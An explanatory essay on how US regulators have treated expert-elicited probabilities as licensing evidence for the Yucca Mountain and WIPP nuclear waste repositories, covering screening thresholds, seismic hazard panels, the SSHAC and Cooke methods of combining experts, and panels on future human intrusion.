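# Expert probabilities as evidence in licensing risks that last millennia: nuclear waste repositories and frontier AI

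## What a repository licence has to show, and what expert elicitation is

A geologic repository is a deep mine that operators fill with radioactive waste and then seal permanently. After that, the rock and the waste packages have to keep the waste away from people for many thousands of years, without maintenance or guards. The United States has opened one, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), in the salt of New Mexico. The country has spent about four decades on a second, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which still has no licence.

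Before a nuclear waste repository can accept waste, a regulator has to conclude that the site will be safe for 10,000 years or more. Much of the evidence comes from boreholes, laboratory tests and the geological record, but some quantities, such as the yearly chance that a volcano will break through the waste, cannot be measured. To estimate these, the US government has used expert elicitation, a formal, documented procedure for obtaining judgments, usually probabilities, from several experts.

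An expert's probability is a personal judgement. Since the 1980s, nuclear regulators have worked on when such a judgement is good enough evidence to grant or refuse a licence. The same question now arises with AI, where researchers state probabilities of catastrophe and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

### Two sites, three agencies

Yucca Mountain would take spent nuclear fuel, which is no longer useful in a reactor, and high-level waste, the residue left after plants dissolve spent fuel to recover parts of it. The mountain is in the desert about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas and is made of volcanic ash more than 10 million years old. WIPP, near Carlsbad, takes transuranic waste, which is material from the defence programme that contains elements heavier than uranium, mainly plutonium.

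The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs both projects and has to make the case for them, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation standard for both. At WIPP, EPA also judges DOE's application, and a 1992 law requires it to judge again every five years (EPA 1995). EPA (1998) certified the site, which allowed DOE to start putting waste underground. At Yucca Mountain, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors, decides and has to apply EPA's limits.

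That second decision has never been made. The NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review*, a staff history, records that DOE applied in June 2008 and asked to withdraw its application in March 2010. A licensing board, the panel that hears objections to an application, suspended the case in September 2011. The NRC's staff finished its safety review in January 2015, after a court had ordered the agency to resume work.

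### Ten thousand years, then a million

A repository's releases may peak very late. According to the Congressional Research Service report *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, DOE at one point projected that releases from Yucca Mountain would peak after about 400,000 years. EPA had nonetheless set the compliance period, the time over which DOE must show that the repository meets the standard, at 10,000 years. That period still applies to WIPP, but a federal appeals court struck it down for Yucca Mountain in 2004 because Congress had told EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's committee had recommended looking at the time of greatest risk, as long as the geology stays stable enough to model. It estimated that the geology would stay that stable for roughly a million years.

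The resulting standard, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), limits the dose an exposed person may get from the repository to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year from then until a million years. *The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Public Health and Safety Standards* (Clark, 2009) compares 100 millirem with the yearly dose that people outdoors in Amargosa Valley, the nearest settlement, get from cosmic rays and the ground.

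Nobody can test a repository for that long. NRC (2013) acknowledges in its rules for the site that engineers have little experience of complex structures that last more than a few hundred years. The geology also changes slowly. The nearest potentially significant fault slips about 0.02 millimetres a year. EPA calculated that this adds up to 20 centimetres in 10,000 years, which would barely affect the repository, and 20 metres in a million years.

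### From a list of events to a spread of doses

DOE makes its case with a performance assessment, a computer model that estimates how the repository behaves and the resulting doses or releases. Analysts start by listing every feature of the site, every event and every slow process that might matter, from cracks in the rock to earthquakes, corrosion and a wetter climate. EPA wants this first list to cover whatever could happen anywhere, before analysts consider what is likely at Yucca Mountain.

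Analysts may then remove an item from the list if its probability falls below a fixed cut-off, the screening threshold, or if leaving it out would not change the results significantly. They group the remaining items into classes (all the credible earthquakes make one class) and build scenarios from them. For each scenario they model water seeping down, packages failing, and radioactive material moving through the rock to a well. The model ends with a hypothetical person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, eats as people in Amargosa Valley do, and drinks two litres of that water a day.

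The analysts know few of the inputs exactly, so they give each uncertain one a probability distribution and run the model many times with different values drawn from those distributions. The runs produce a distribution of possible doses for each future year, with each scenario weighted by its probability. The NRC compares the mean with the dose limit.

The test for WIPP is different because the standard itself includes probabilities. *Containment requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires DOE to add up all the radioactivity that might escape in 10,000 years. The chance that the total exceeds a tabulated amount must be below one in 10, and the chance that it exceeds ten times that amount must be below one in 1,000.

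### One in 100 million a year

Geologists usually state the chance of a rare event as an annual frequency, the expected number of events per year. To turn a frequency *f* into the probability *P* of at least one event in *T* years, take the chance that nothing happens in any of those years and subtract it from one:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, which is very nearly *f* × *T* when that product is small.

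*Limits on performance assessments* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) sets the screening threshold for Yucca Mountain at one chance in 100 million per year, which is one in 10,000 over 10,000 years. EPA's older rules used the 10,000-year form, and Clark gives the two as equivalent.

An annual frequency of one in 100 million is equivalent to a probability of one in 10,000 only over 10,000 years. Over a million years it amounts to about one in 100, so DOE may leave out an event with almost that chance of happening before the compliance period ends. If EPA had applied "one in 10,000" to the whole million years, the cut-off would have been a hundred times stricter. Multiplying the annual frequency by the number of years also fails for more common events over long periods. At one in 100,000 per year, it gives 0.1 over 10,000 years, close to the exact 0.095. Over a million years it gives 10,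 which is impossible for a probability, while the exact figure is almost 1.

All of this assumes that the frequency stays the same from year to year. That assumption is open to doubt for volcanoes near Yucca Mountain, because past eruptions clustered around 1 million and 4 million years ago, and the volume of erupted material has declined over the last 10 million years.

The published estimates EPA reported for the chance of a volcano disrupting the repository range from one in a million per year to about one in 2 billion per year. Over 10,000 years, that is from one in 100 to less than one in 180,000. The screening threshold lies between these, so whether the model included a volcano at all could depend on whose estimate one used.

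Suppose, for illustration, that an eruption would give the person at the well a dose of 1,000 millirem a year from then on. If eruptions have a frequency of one in 100 million a year, the chance that one has happened by year 10,000 is one in 10,000, which adds 0.1 millirem to the mean annual dose. If the frequency is one in a million a year, with the same rock and packages, the addition is about 10 millirem, two-thirds of the limit.

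### Judgment, elicitation and peer review

*Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996), the NRC staff's guidance to DOE, defines the relevant terms. The broadest is expert judgment, which covers any qualified person's opinion used as technical information, however it was obtained. Every branch of science and engineering relies on it. For example, a hydrologist exercises expert judgment when choosing one equation over another to describe water moving through rock, often without writing down why.

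Expert elicitation is a formal way of getting probabilities from experts. In 1992 and 1993 an NRC contractor, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, used it to get probabilities for the future climate around Yucca Mountain. Climate models of the time could not project conditions for so small an area, and the amount of rain that soaks into the mountain might dominate the result. The organisers chose the experts through nominations from their peers, took them to the site, trained them in stating probabilities, and recorded each session on video. Each expert also wrote a short paper giving the scientific reasons for their probabilities.

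In peer review, unlike expert elicitation, independent experts assess work that already exists. When the NRC circulated a first draft of NUREG-1150, its study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants, panels of outside reviewers criticised how the study had gathered expert opinion, and the NRC made the procedure stricter. The reviewers did not estimate any accident probabilities themselves. Peer review and elicitation are easy to confuse in a licensing case because both bring respected scientists together and end in a report. But approving a method does not produce a probability, and an elicited probability has not been independently reviewed just because experts supplied it.

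Besides the subject-matter experts who supply the probabilities, an elicitation needs a normative expert and a generalist, who give no judgments on the subject. The normative expert, trained in statistics and decision analysis, teaches the subject-matter experts to express their beliefs as probabilities and warns them about common biases. The generalist, who for a climate panel might be a specialist in performance assessment, knows what that assessment needs and keeps the questions useful to it. Kotra and colleagues lay out nine steps for an elicitation, from defining its objective to documenting it.

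### Degrees of belief

Experts give subjective probabilities, which Kotra and colleagues describe as "degrees of belief". A volcanologist who says "one in 100 million per year" has no long record to check her figure against, unlike a casino, which can check its odds against thousands of spins of the wheel. Her figure expresses how strongly she believes something, given the evidence she knows, and a colleague with the same evidence may give a different figure without having made a mistake in arithmetic or geology.

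Two kinds of uncertainty go into it. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in nature. Even someone who knew the exact frequency of eruptions could not tell in which century the next would come. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, in this case because nobody knows that frequency. More research can reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory.

Real questions involve both. Kotra and colleagues give the example of a few boreholes drilled to find out how easily water passes through a body of rock. The rock varies from place to place, so a small sample may mislead, and undiscovered faults could matter more than anything in the samples. Each expert might then give a probability distribution for the permeability of the whole body, which the performance assessment can use directly as an input.

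The same can be done for a frequency. If an expert's belief is divided evenly between one in a billion per year and one in 10 million, her average is about one in 20 million. That is five times the screening threshold, although half of her belief lies well below it. Such averages lean heavily towards the highest value anyone takes seriously. When several experts disagree, the method used to combine their judgments can therefore affect the result as much as the geology does.

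### Less than proof

No regulator has asked DOE to prove that a repository will work, and NRC says that proof "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". NRC requires "reasonable assurance" of safety during operation, before closure, and "reasonable expectation" for the long period afterwards. EPA also uses "reasonable expectation" for WIPP. NRC's earlier, general rules required "reasonable assurance" for the far future too, with the same allowance for "the time period, hazards, and uncertainties involved", so one can infer little from the change in wording alone.

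In the NRC's *Reasonable expectation*, the Commission accepts less than absolute proof because absolute proof is impossible here. It also bars applicants from dropping an important parameter merely because they cannot quantify it precisely, and it directs them to consider the full range of defensible values, not only extreme cases. Applicants therefore need a distribution even for a parameter they cannot measure. The rules accept that "prevalent expert judgment" may supplement limited data. The Academy's committee had gone further, writing of the uncertainty left after all reasonable research that "the only defense against it is to rely on informed judgment".

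One large exception is accidental drilling into the waste by people in the far future. NRC holds that its probability can't be estimated from history or geology, so DOE has to assume that the drilling happens and show how well the repository would withstand it. A scenario fixed by rule in this way is called a stylized scenario, and it replaces the probability estimate.

Everywhere else, the number has to withstand scrutiny at a hearing. EPA expects the NRC to examine the data, assumptions and models behind a dose estimate even when the mean falls far below the limit. An elicited probability adds no new measurements. At best, it fairly summarizes what the existing ones support. A licensing board may use only the evidence in the record, but it has wide discretion over how much weight to give each piece. Kotra and colleagues told DOE that NRC staff could not predict how much weight, if any,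 a board would give to formally elicited opinion compared with expert opinion obtained another way.

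## Reactor and earthquake panels, 1985 to 1997: combining experts who disagree

American nuclear regulators first used formal elicitation to study reactor accidents. In 1975 the NRC finished its first estimate of how often a power reactor might suffer a severe accident. The study covered two plants and used probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts trace the sequences of failures that could end in a core meltdown and assign a probability to each failure. In the 1980s the agency repeated the work with better methods in NUREG-1150, which covered five plants.

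Plant records can supply failure rates for pumps and valves, but no such records exist for what happens after a core melts, such as how far the pressure in the containment building jumps when molten fuel breaks out of the reactor vessel. The analysts therefore collected probabilities from experts. The NRC published a first draft in February 1987 and received comments from the public, the American Nuclear Society and two review panels. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, report that critics wanted principles for collecting and using expert opinion. The analysts responded by choosing experts for diversity of opinion, training them to resist common biases in judging probabilities, and documenting the results in full. The NRC also divided the procedure into nine steps.

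In June 1989 the NRC published a second draft and appointed a new committee to review it. According to the NRC's *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, the committee had to judge whether the new draft addressed the comments on the first and whether it was appropriate to cut off results below some very low frequency. The final version came out in 1990.

Experts in NUREG-1150 could remain completely anonymous if they wished, but this practice did not last. Kotra and colleagues describe a later elicitation, run jointly by the NRC and the European Commission, in which 16 experts gave probabilities for how radioactive material spreads through the air and settles. The organisers expected these experts to let their names be attached to their probabilities and reasons if needed, for example in an independent peer review. This matters for licensing because nobody can question an anonymous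 expert at a hearing.

### Two studies of the same earthquakes

In the mid-1980s the NRC also paid the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the earthquake hazard at 69 reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains, and it recommended that the industry make its own estimate. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the utilities, covered 56 of the 69. Both studies produced hazard curves for each site, which give the annual frequency of shaking stronger than any chosen level. Geologists disagree about what causes large earthquakes in the eastern United States because they are so rare there, and both teams therefore relied on formally elicited expert judgments.

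The two studies used essentially the same data and got significantly different results. Kotra and colleagues cite a 1987 comparison, led by a Livermore scientist, that traced the gap mainly to how each study combined its experts' answers. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the fullest later review, is more cautious. It names both the inputs and the procedures as key reasons, and says that several attempts to explain the gap had never been completely satisfactory. The disagreement still had a clear pattern, with the mean hazard curves far apart at most sites and the medians much closer.

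Many differences in procedure could have caused this. Livermore elicited judgments from its experts individually, treating earthquake sources and ground motion separately, and its staff combined the answers. EPRI had teams of geoscientists interpret the sources, and its analysts weighted a set of published and in-house models for ground motion. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Use of Expert Elicitation in Predicting the Probability of Volcanic Events*, a 2007 slide presentation, adds that the studies differed in whether they used interviews or questionnaires, how much the experts met, and what feedback they received.

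Livermore consulted its experts a second time to improve its estimates of uncertainty. The NRC proposed a siting rule that would have accepted either method, letting applicants choose between two procedures known to give different answers.

### What one expert can do to an average

Suppose five experts estimate the annual frequency of an event, and four of them say one in a million. The table shows the combined estimate for two possible answers from the fifth.

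| Way of combining | Fifth expert says one in 1,000 | Fifth expert says one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | one in 5,000 | one in 1.25 million |
| Geometric mean | one in 250,000 | one in 4 million |
| Median | one in a million | one in a million |

The arithmetic mean adds the five numbers and divides by five. A single high answer multiplies it by 200, while a single low answer hardly changes it. The geometric mean multiplies the numbers and takes the fifth root, so an answer a thousand times too high shifts it by the same factor as one a thousand times too low. The median does not depend on how far the fifth expert is from the others. A few high answers on Livermore's panel that EPRI's lacked would explain why the two panels' means were far apart while their medians were close.

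The arithmetic mean is still defensible. If a regulator thinks the five experts are equally likely to be right, there is a one-in-five chance that the event happens once in 1,000 years, and that alone makes its probability next year one in 5,000. Using the median amounts to assuming that the fifth expert is wrong. The weak point in the case for the arithmetic mean is the assumption that all five are equally credible. With a geometric mean, a single estimate of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other experts think.

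Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, show how much the choice of averaging method can matter even with two experts. If the experts give an event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is about 0.1. But the geometric mean for the event not happening is also about 0.1, and the two chances have to add up to one, so rescaling them gives 0.5 again. For very small frequencies, however, rescaling changes almost nothing and the gap remains. That matters at Yucca Mountain, where the NRC judges the mean dose.

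### The SSHAC answer: represent the field

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), seven people led by Robert Budnitz. Some of the sponsors and participants wanted it to decide which of the two studies was right. The committee declined and wrote a procedure for future studies, because it had concluded that the differences came mostly from how people had run the studies and much less from the earth science.

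*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), a shorter account, lists what had gone wrong in earlier work. It was unclear who was responsible for the combined result. The experts did not meet enough, and they did not know whether their role was to argue for their own models or to judge everybody's. Sponsors had fixed the formula for combining answers before hearing any. Nobody knew how to handle outliers. For example, one study had included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the highest grade on the scale of earthquake damage, would strike throughout the northeastern United States.

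On a panel of five, equal weighting gives the outlier a fifth of the total, and an organiser who reduces that weight seems to be imposing a personal opinion. The committee instead treated the panel as a sample of a much larger field, and said the study should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of what the informed technical community would conclude. If the panel, perhaps including the outlier, agrees that only one specialist in a hundred holds the outlier's view, that view should get a weight of one in a hundred.

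In the example above, giving the fifth expert a weight of one in a hundred lowers the mean from one in 5,000 to about one in 90,000. That is still eleven times the other experts' estimate, and nine-tenths of it comes from the fifth expert. Applying the SSHAC argument therefore greatly reduces an outlier's influence on an arithmetic mean but does not remove it.

The procedure has four levels, which rise in cost and complexity. At the first three, a "technical integrator", who may be one person or a small team, is responsible for assessing the evidence and the range of views. At the lowest level this is done through a literature review. Only the fourth level requires a formal panel, led by a technical facilitator/integrator who runs workshops where outside proponents defend particular models and panel members evaluate them. Each member first gives a personal assessment and then estimates the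 distribution of views across the whole field. Budnitz and colleagues hope the panel will agree that a particular distribution fairly represents the field, which does not require members to agree on the science.

The process aims to end with equal weights for all the experts. According to Budnitz and colleagues, equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent of each other or all dependent to about the same degree. The workshops are meant to create these conditions by giving everyone the same data and arguments. If the workshops fail, the leader may reduce an expert's weight or remove the expert.

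The SSHAC procedure gives the leader a lot of power, and the main safeguard is that independent reviewers watch the process as it runs. A review by the National Academies credits the procedure with a consistent and systematic way of eliciting and combining diverse opinion. A deeper problem is that the committee aimed for stability: it wanted results that would hold for five to ten years unless important new information turned up. Two careful studies of the same field could agree with each other and share the field's errors, and the procedure would not reveal this because none of its seven steps scores the experts on questions whose answers are known.

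SSHAC is now the standard method for hazard studies at American nuclear sites. The NRC requires reactor applicants to address the uncertainty in their earthquake estimates, and it has issued two further guides on running SSHAC studies. Coppersmith, in *Development of Volcanic Hazard Analysis Methodologies for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, counts the 1996 study of volcanoes at Yucca Mountain among the first applications and says that several other countries have since adopted the method. Coppersmith was a member of the committee and worked on the 1996 study.

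The Idaho National Laboratory, a nuclear research site on a volcanic plain, commissioned a study of its volcanic hazard that ran from 2021 to 2024. Bebbington, in *New Frontiers in Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis*, describes it as a Level 3 study, so a seven-member integration team did the assessment without a formal panel like Yucca Mountain's. The team needed new techniques to estimate where and how often vents would open.

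### Cooke's answer: test the experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, took the opposite view of what a regulator needs. His method, the Classical Model, weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers, regardless of their reputation in the field.

The analyst first collects seed questions, typically about ten. Each concerns a quantity from the experts' own field whose true value the analyst knows, or will soon learn, and the experts don't. For each one an expert states three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If *N* is the number of questions, *p* the share that each bin should catch and *s* the share that it did catch,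 the test statistic is

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least that large by bad luck, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. On ten questions, an expert with one true value beyond each end of the stated ranges, and the other eight split evenly about the median, scores 0.83. With two beyond each end the score falls to 0.10, and with three to 0.002. Four misses out of ten, from ranges that should miss once in ten, are therefore not enough to rule out bad luck at the usual 5% level.

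An information score then rewards distributions that are narrow relative to a flat distribution over the whole range the panel considered, slightly extended. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, but experts below a calibration cut-off get no weight. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the same seed questions. Calibration scores differ between experts by factors of thousands and information scores by much less, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

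Most experts scored on technical panels gave ranges that did not match how often they were right, even though they were professionals answering questions from their own fields. Calleo's *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) recomputed the scores from 45 published studies and found that 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 later panels, from 2006 to 2015, were statistically accurate.

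### Does weighting by performance work?

Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the seed questions in 44 of the 45 older studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison used Cooke's own scoring formula on the same questions that had determined the weights, so it cannot show that the advantage carries over to new questions.

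A better test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the result on the rest. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, did this for 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine, which could be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found that it had a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not across an enlarged set of 40.

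Cooke objects that testing his method on a left-out question is unfair to it. In his example, two experts put the chance of heads at 0.8 and 0.2, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often, so they deserve equal weight and together predict 0.5. Removing one tail from the record makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combination gives the missing tail a chance of 0.32. Over ten tosses, this cuts the method's score to about a hundredth of what it should be.

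Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, in every possible split, and tested them on the other 20%. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. It won because its distributions were about twice as informative, meaning narrower. On the held-out questions they were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with only about three-quarters of their calibration score. In a panel with ten seed questions, each test uses only two, which can hardly reveal that a range is too narrow. Colson and Cooke reply that the low power affects both methods equally. That is true of the calibration scores, but a short test doesn't weaken the information score, so it favours whichever method gives the narrower answer. A regulator who worries mainly about underestimating a hazard has reason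 to discount the 26 wins somewhat.

Other evidence is mixed. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a Bayesian method of combining expert judgments on the 45 older studies. The method had a 0.999 probability of beating equal weighting and a 0.66 probability of beating Cooke's method. Equal weighting can evidently be improved on, and Cooke's method came close to the new one even on the leave-one-out test, which Cooke considers biased against his method.

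Calleo's study, the newest, raises a different problem, which is that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent. Analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, and one unforeseen shock can then push many true values the same way. In three panels, sets of 18 to 21 related questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, the standard score failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have failed 5%. The problem can also affect the cross-validation studies, because if related questions land on both sides of a split, the test rewards experts who happened to be right about one shared event.

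Calleo also simulated how much the weights help on new questions. Weights proportional to the scores, without a cut-off, reduced the error by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. Weights with the usual optimised cut-off gave little or no improvement, because almost all the weight went to one or two experts. In a real panel on political violence, all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, and the optimised weights gave one of them 98% of the total.

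So the choice between SSHAC and Cooke depends partly on what a regulator wants from a panel. In the five-expert example, a panel following SSHAC would consider how many specialists share the fifth expert's opinion. Cooke's method would weight the fifth expert by performance on the seed questions, and the mean could end up anywhere from one in a million to nearly one in 1,000. Cooke's method is better for a lone dissenter who is right, provided the seed questions are good. But a regulator who has to defend a decision in public can more easily explain a number that represents a whole field than one that rests on a single person's answers to ten questions.

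### Seed questions and events nobody will see

Colson and Cooke acknowledge that true validation is rarely possible, since analysts turn to experts when nobody can observe the quantity. Validation is even harder for a repository than for most of their panels. Suppose experts estimate an annual eruption frequency of one in 100 million for each of 1,000 similar sites, and geologists watch every site for a century. If the true frequency is a hundred times higher, at one in a million, the chance of seeing even one eruption is about one in ten.

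Seed questions can still reveal overconfidence. A panel could, for example, estimate the ages of lava flows before a laboratory dates them. If a volcanologist's 90% ranges contain the true age only half the time, there is no good reason to trust that person's range for an eruption frequency any more than those.

They provide much less information about the extremes, which often determine the result. Suppose an expert assigns 96% probability to a frequency of one in a billion per year and 4% to one in a million. Her 5%, 50% and 95% values are all one in a billion, below the screening threshold of one in 100 million. Her mean is about one in 25 million, four times the threshold. In the standard format, experts give no values beyond the 95% point, and Cooke's method fills in that tail with a fixed rule. Even if experts did specify the tail, ten questions would be too few to check it.

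Seed questions also cannot test an assumption that all the experts share. An expert may date old lava flows accurately but be wrong to assume that future eruptions will follow the pattern of past ones, and the annual frequency depends on both the dates and the assumption.

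## Asking experts about future societies, 1990 to 1995

The main hazard at WIPP was that people would disturb the waste. Sandia National Laboratories, the weapons laboratory in Albuquerque that ran the site's performance assessment, had calculated that no radioactive material would leave the sealed salt for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed it. But an oil company in the far future, unaware of the waste, might drill into it.

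EPA's 1985 standard required DOE to account for accidental drilling into a repository, but capped the assumed rate at 30 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years. The rooms that hold waste cover about 0.11 square kilometres, so the cap amounts to three or four holes through the waste. In early performance assessments that used EPA's assumptions, drilling dominated the results at WIPP and releases looked as if they could exceed the standard, according to *Reasonableness of human intrusion provisions in EPA's HLW standard* (HLW is high-level waste). DOE therefore stood to gain if experts thought drilling less likely than the cap implied.

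### Four teams and 10,000 years

Sandia asked 71 people and organisations for nominations in 1990 and got 126 names. Three professors then picked 16 people, including a sociologist, a historian, a climate specialist and a lawyer from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) reports that the 16 formed four teams, named Boston, Southwest, Washington A and Washington B after where most members lived. Each team had to describe the societies that might live near WIPP over the next 10,000 years, list the ways those people might accidentally break into the repository, and estimate how likely this was. The teams toured the site, trained in stating probabilities, worked for two months and came back for tape-recorded sessions with a decision analyst.

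The Southwest team, which included Gregory Benford, an astrophysicist who also writes science fiction, drew a tree of possible futures. The members first estimated a 0.1% chance that the United States would control the area for the whole period. For the much likelier case in which it lost control, they considered whether technology would keep growing (47.5%), decline for good (8.75%) or seesaw between collapse and recovery (43.75%). They put the chance of an accidental intrusion at 2%, 11.3% and 13.8% respectively. Multiplying along each branch and adding the results gives about 8%. Three-quarters of this comes from the seesaw, because people in such a world may forget the site and later relearn how to drill. These figures are averages, and the four members' own totals ranged from 3% to 22%.

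The other teams broke the problem down differently. The table gives the chance that people looking for resources reach the waste by accident at least once in 10,000 years.

| Team | How it divided up the future | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Technology, population, price of materials, local industry, memory of the site | 3.7% |
| Southwest | Who governs, and the path of technology | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Four patterns of resource use, from massive growth to a steady state | 20% |
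| Washington B | Wealth and technology, government control, climate, resource prices | 1.0% |

Hora and colleagues declined to combine the four answers because the teams had defined intrusion differently. The Southwest figure includes excavation, while those from Boston and Washington B cover only drilling for oil and gas. These definitions explain some of the twentyfold spread, but nobody can say how much. A gap remains even when every kind of accident is counted, since the Washington A members' totals then range from 37% to 70%.

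The Boston team's answer depends heavily on its assumption that oil and gas drilling would last only 300 years. The team expected companies to drill at a rate of about 29 boreholes per square mile per 10,000 years during that time, and thought that afterward the oil and gas would be gone or people would be using other energy. If drilling continued at the same rate for the full 10,000 years, the chance of a hole through the waste would be about 72% instead of 3.7%.

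Some answers had little support. After the meeting, the organisers wrote to the Boston members asking about wells for injecting waste underground. Three replied, without giving reasons, and the rates they gave imply chances of 1%, 29% and 82% that such a well would hit the repository.

### Would anyone read the warning?

EPA's standard also allowed DOE to assume less drilling if markers at the site would warn people off. Sandia therefore set up a second panel of 13 experts in two teams, which first met in November 1991. Trauth, Hora and Guzowski (1993) report in *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* that the panel included linguists, anthropologists, materials scientists and astronomers. The teams designed marker systems and estimated how long these would last and whether people would understand them. Team B proposed earth banks 30 feet high, granite monoliths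 with warnings in pictures and several languages, and buried capsules with inscriptions for anyone who started digging.

Every member of Team A gave the team's markers at least a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The members thought markers would do as well or better in a society with little technology, because an advanced one might be able to clear the whole site. Team B gave its markers an 85% chance in an advanced society and 40% in a primitive one. Each team was judging its own design, but both designs relied on earthworks and carved stone, so it is hard to attribute the opposite trends to the designs.

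The experts' estimates varied more on whether people would understand the markers. In one case that Trauth and colleagues gave them, people with less technology than today's are drilling for water 10,000 years from now, and the markers are still standing. Three members of Team A gave a 1% chance that these drillers would read the warning correctly, and one gave 50%. Multiplying each member's figure by their own probability that the markers survive gives a range from under 1% to 40%.

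The organisers had also asked whether people who understood the warning would obey it, but neither team would give a probability. Team A argued that anyone who drills after understanding the message does so deliberately, and that the standard covers only accidental intrusion. That is a fair reading of the standard, but deliberate drilling could still harm people nearby.

Two of the four futures teams recommended considering no markers, since markers could draw attention to the site. The Boston team judged archaeologists fifty times more likely to dig if WIPP survived as a myth than if everyone had forgotten it.

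DOE wanted to turn all this into a single intrusion rate that changed over time, as *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* describes. But EPA refused DOE's later request for credit for markers, according to the Department of Energy's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014 for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014).

### The case for writing the guess down

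Hora and colleagues defend the exercise by arguing that a performance assessment needs some figure for future drilling, and that this figure will come from somebody's judgment. "The choice is not whether expert judgment will be used," they write, but whether analysts collect it openly, with reasons attached, or leave it unstated, which makes its influence harder to see.

The panel's records support them. One Washington A member first put the chance of accidental intrusion at 7%, but when the analyst took him through the estimate step by step, his answers came to 70%. The breakdown showed that he had first assumed that guards or other active controls would protect the site for a long time, whereas he assumed none in his detailed answers.

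Publishing the experts' probabilities also lets outsiders find mistakes. The summary of the 1991 study gives Washington B's estimate as 0.93 boreholes per square mile, but the team's own probabilities imply about 0.23. The larger figure seems to come from multiplying by the 80% chance that government control holds instead of the 20% chance that it fails. Anyone with the report can check this, which would be impossible if an analyst had entered a drilling rate directly into the model.

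Hora and von Winterfeldt (1997), in *Nuclear Waste and Future Societies*, add that thinking through possible futures, even without the numbers, helps engineers build a repository that can withstand many different threats. The 1991 study had already described the qualitative findings as perhaps its most valuable part and called predicting what the future will be "folly".

This concession weakens the case for using the probabilities in a licence application. An engineer can work from a list of possible futures without knowing how likely each one is, but a performance assessment needs the likelihoods. These are harder to check than most expert probabilities. Cooke's method tests experts on seed questions from their own field, but no seed question resembles one about the politics of New Mexico in the year 7000. A reader can see that the Boston result depends on drilling ending within 300 years,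 but can't check whether it will.

### The Academy's answer and the rules

Congress asked a National Academy of Sciences committee whether science could support a prediction of the probability that people would breach the Yucca Mountain repository within 10,000 years. In *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*, published in August 1995, the committee found no scientific basis for estimating that probability. It gave the behaviour of human society over very long periods as an example of something "beyond the limits of scientific analysis". It recommended instead a stylized scenario in which someone drills into the repository.

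The same committee accepted informed judgment about the geology. The difference is reasonable, because volcanoes and faults near Yucca Mountain have left a record millions of years long. The record of drilling for oil and gas covers little more than a century, and a new source of energy could end the drilling within a few generations.

"No scientific basis" may still be too strong a description of some of the panels' conclusions. All four teams doubted that government control of the site would last, and the history of governments gives good grounds for this. Their doubt supports a rule barring DOE from counting on guards, but it doesn't provide a drilling rate.

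EPA's criteria for judging WIPP, issued in February 1996, followed the same approach, although the law bound EPA to the Academy's advice only for Yucca Mountain. Under "future state assumptions" (40 CFR 194.25), DOE must assume that conditions stay as they were when it prepared its application, except for geology, water and climate. EPA's *WIPP 1998 Compliance Certification Documents* state that the purpose is to "minimize the impact of inherently conjectural specifications of future states". DOE still needed a drilling rate because the WIPP standard limits the probability of releases. Under section 194.33, DOE counts the deep holes that companies drilled over the previous 100 years in the Delaware Basin, the oil and gas region around WIPP, and assumes that drilling continues at that rate, at random times and places, for 10,000 years.

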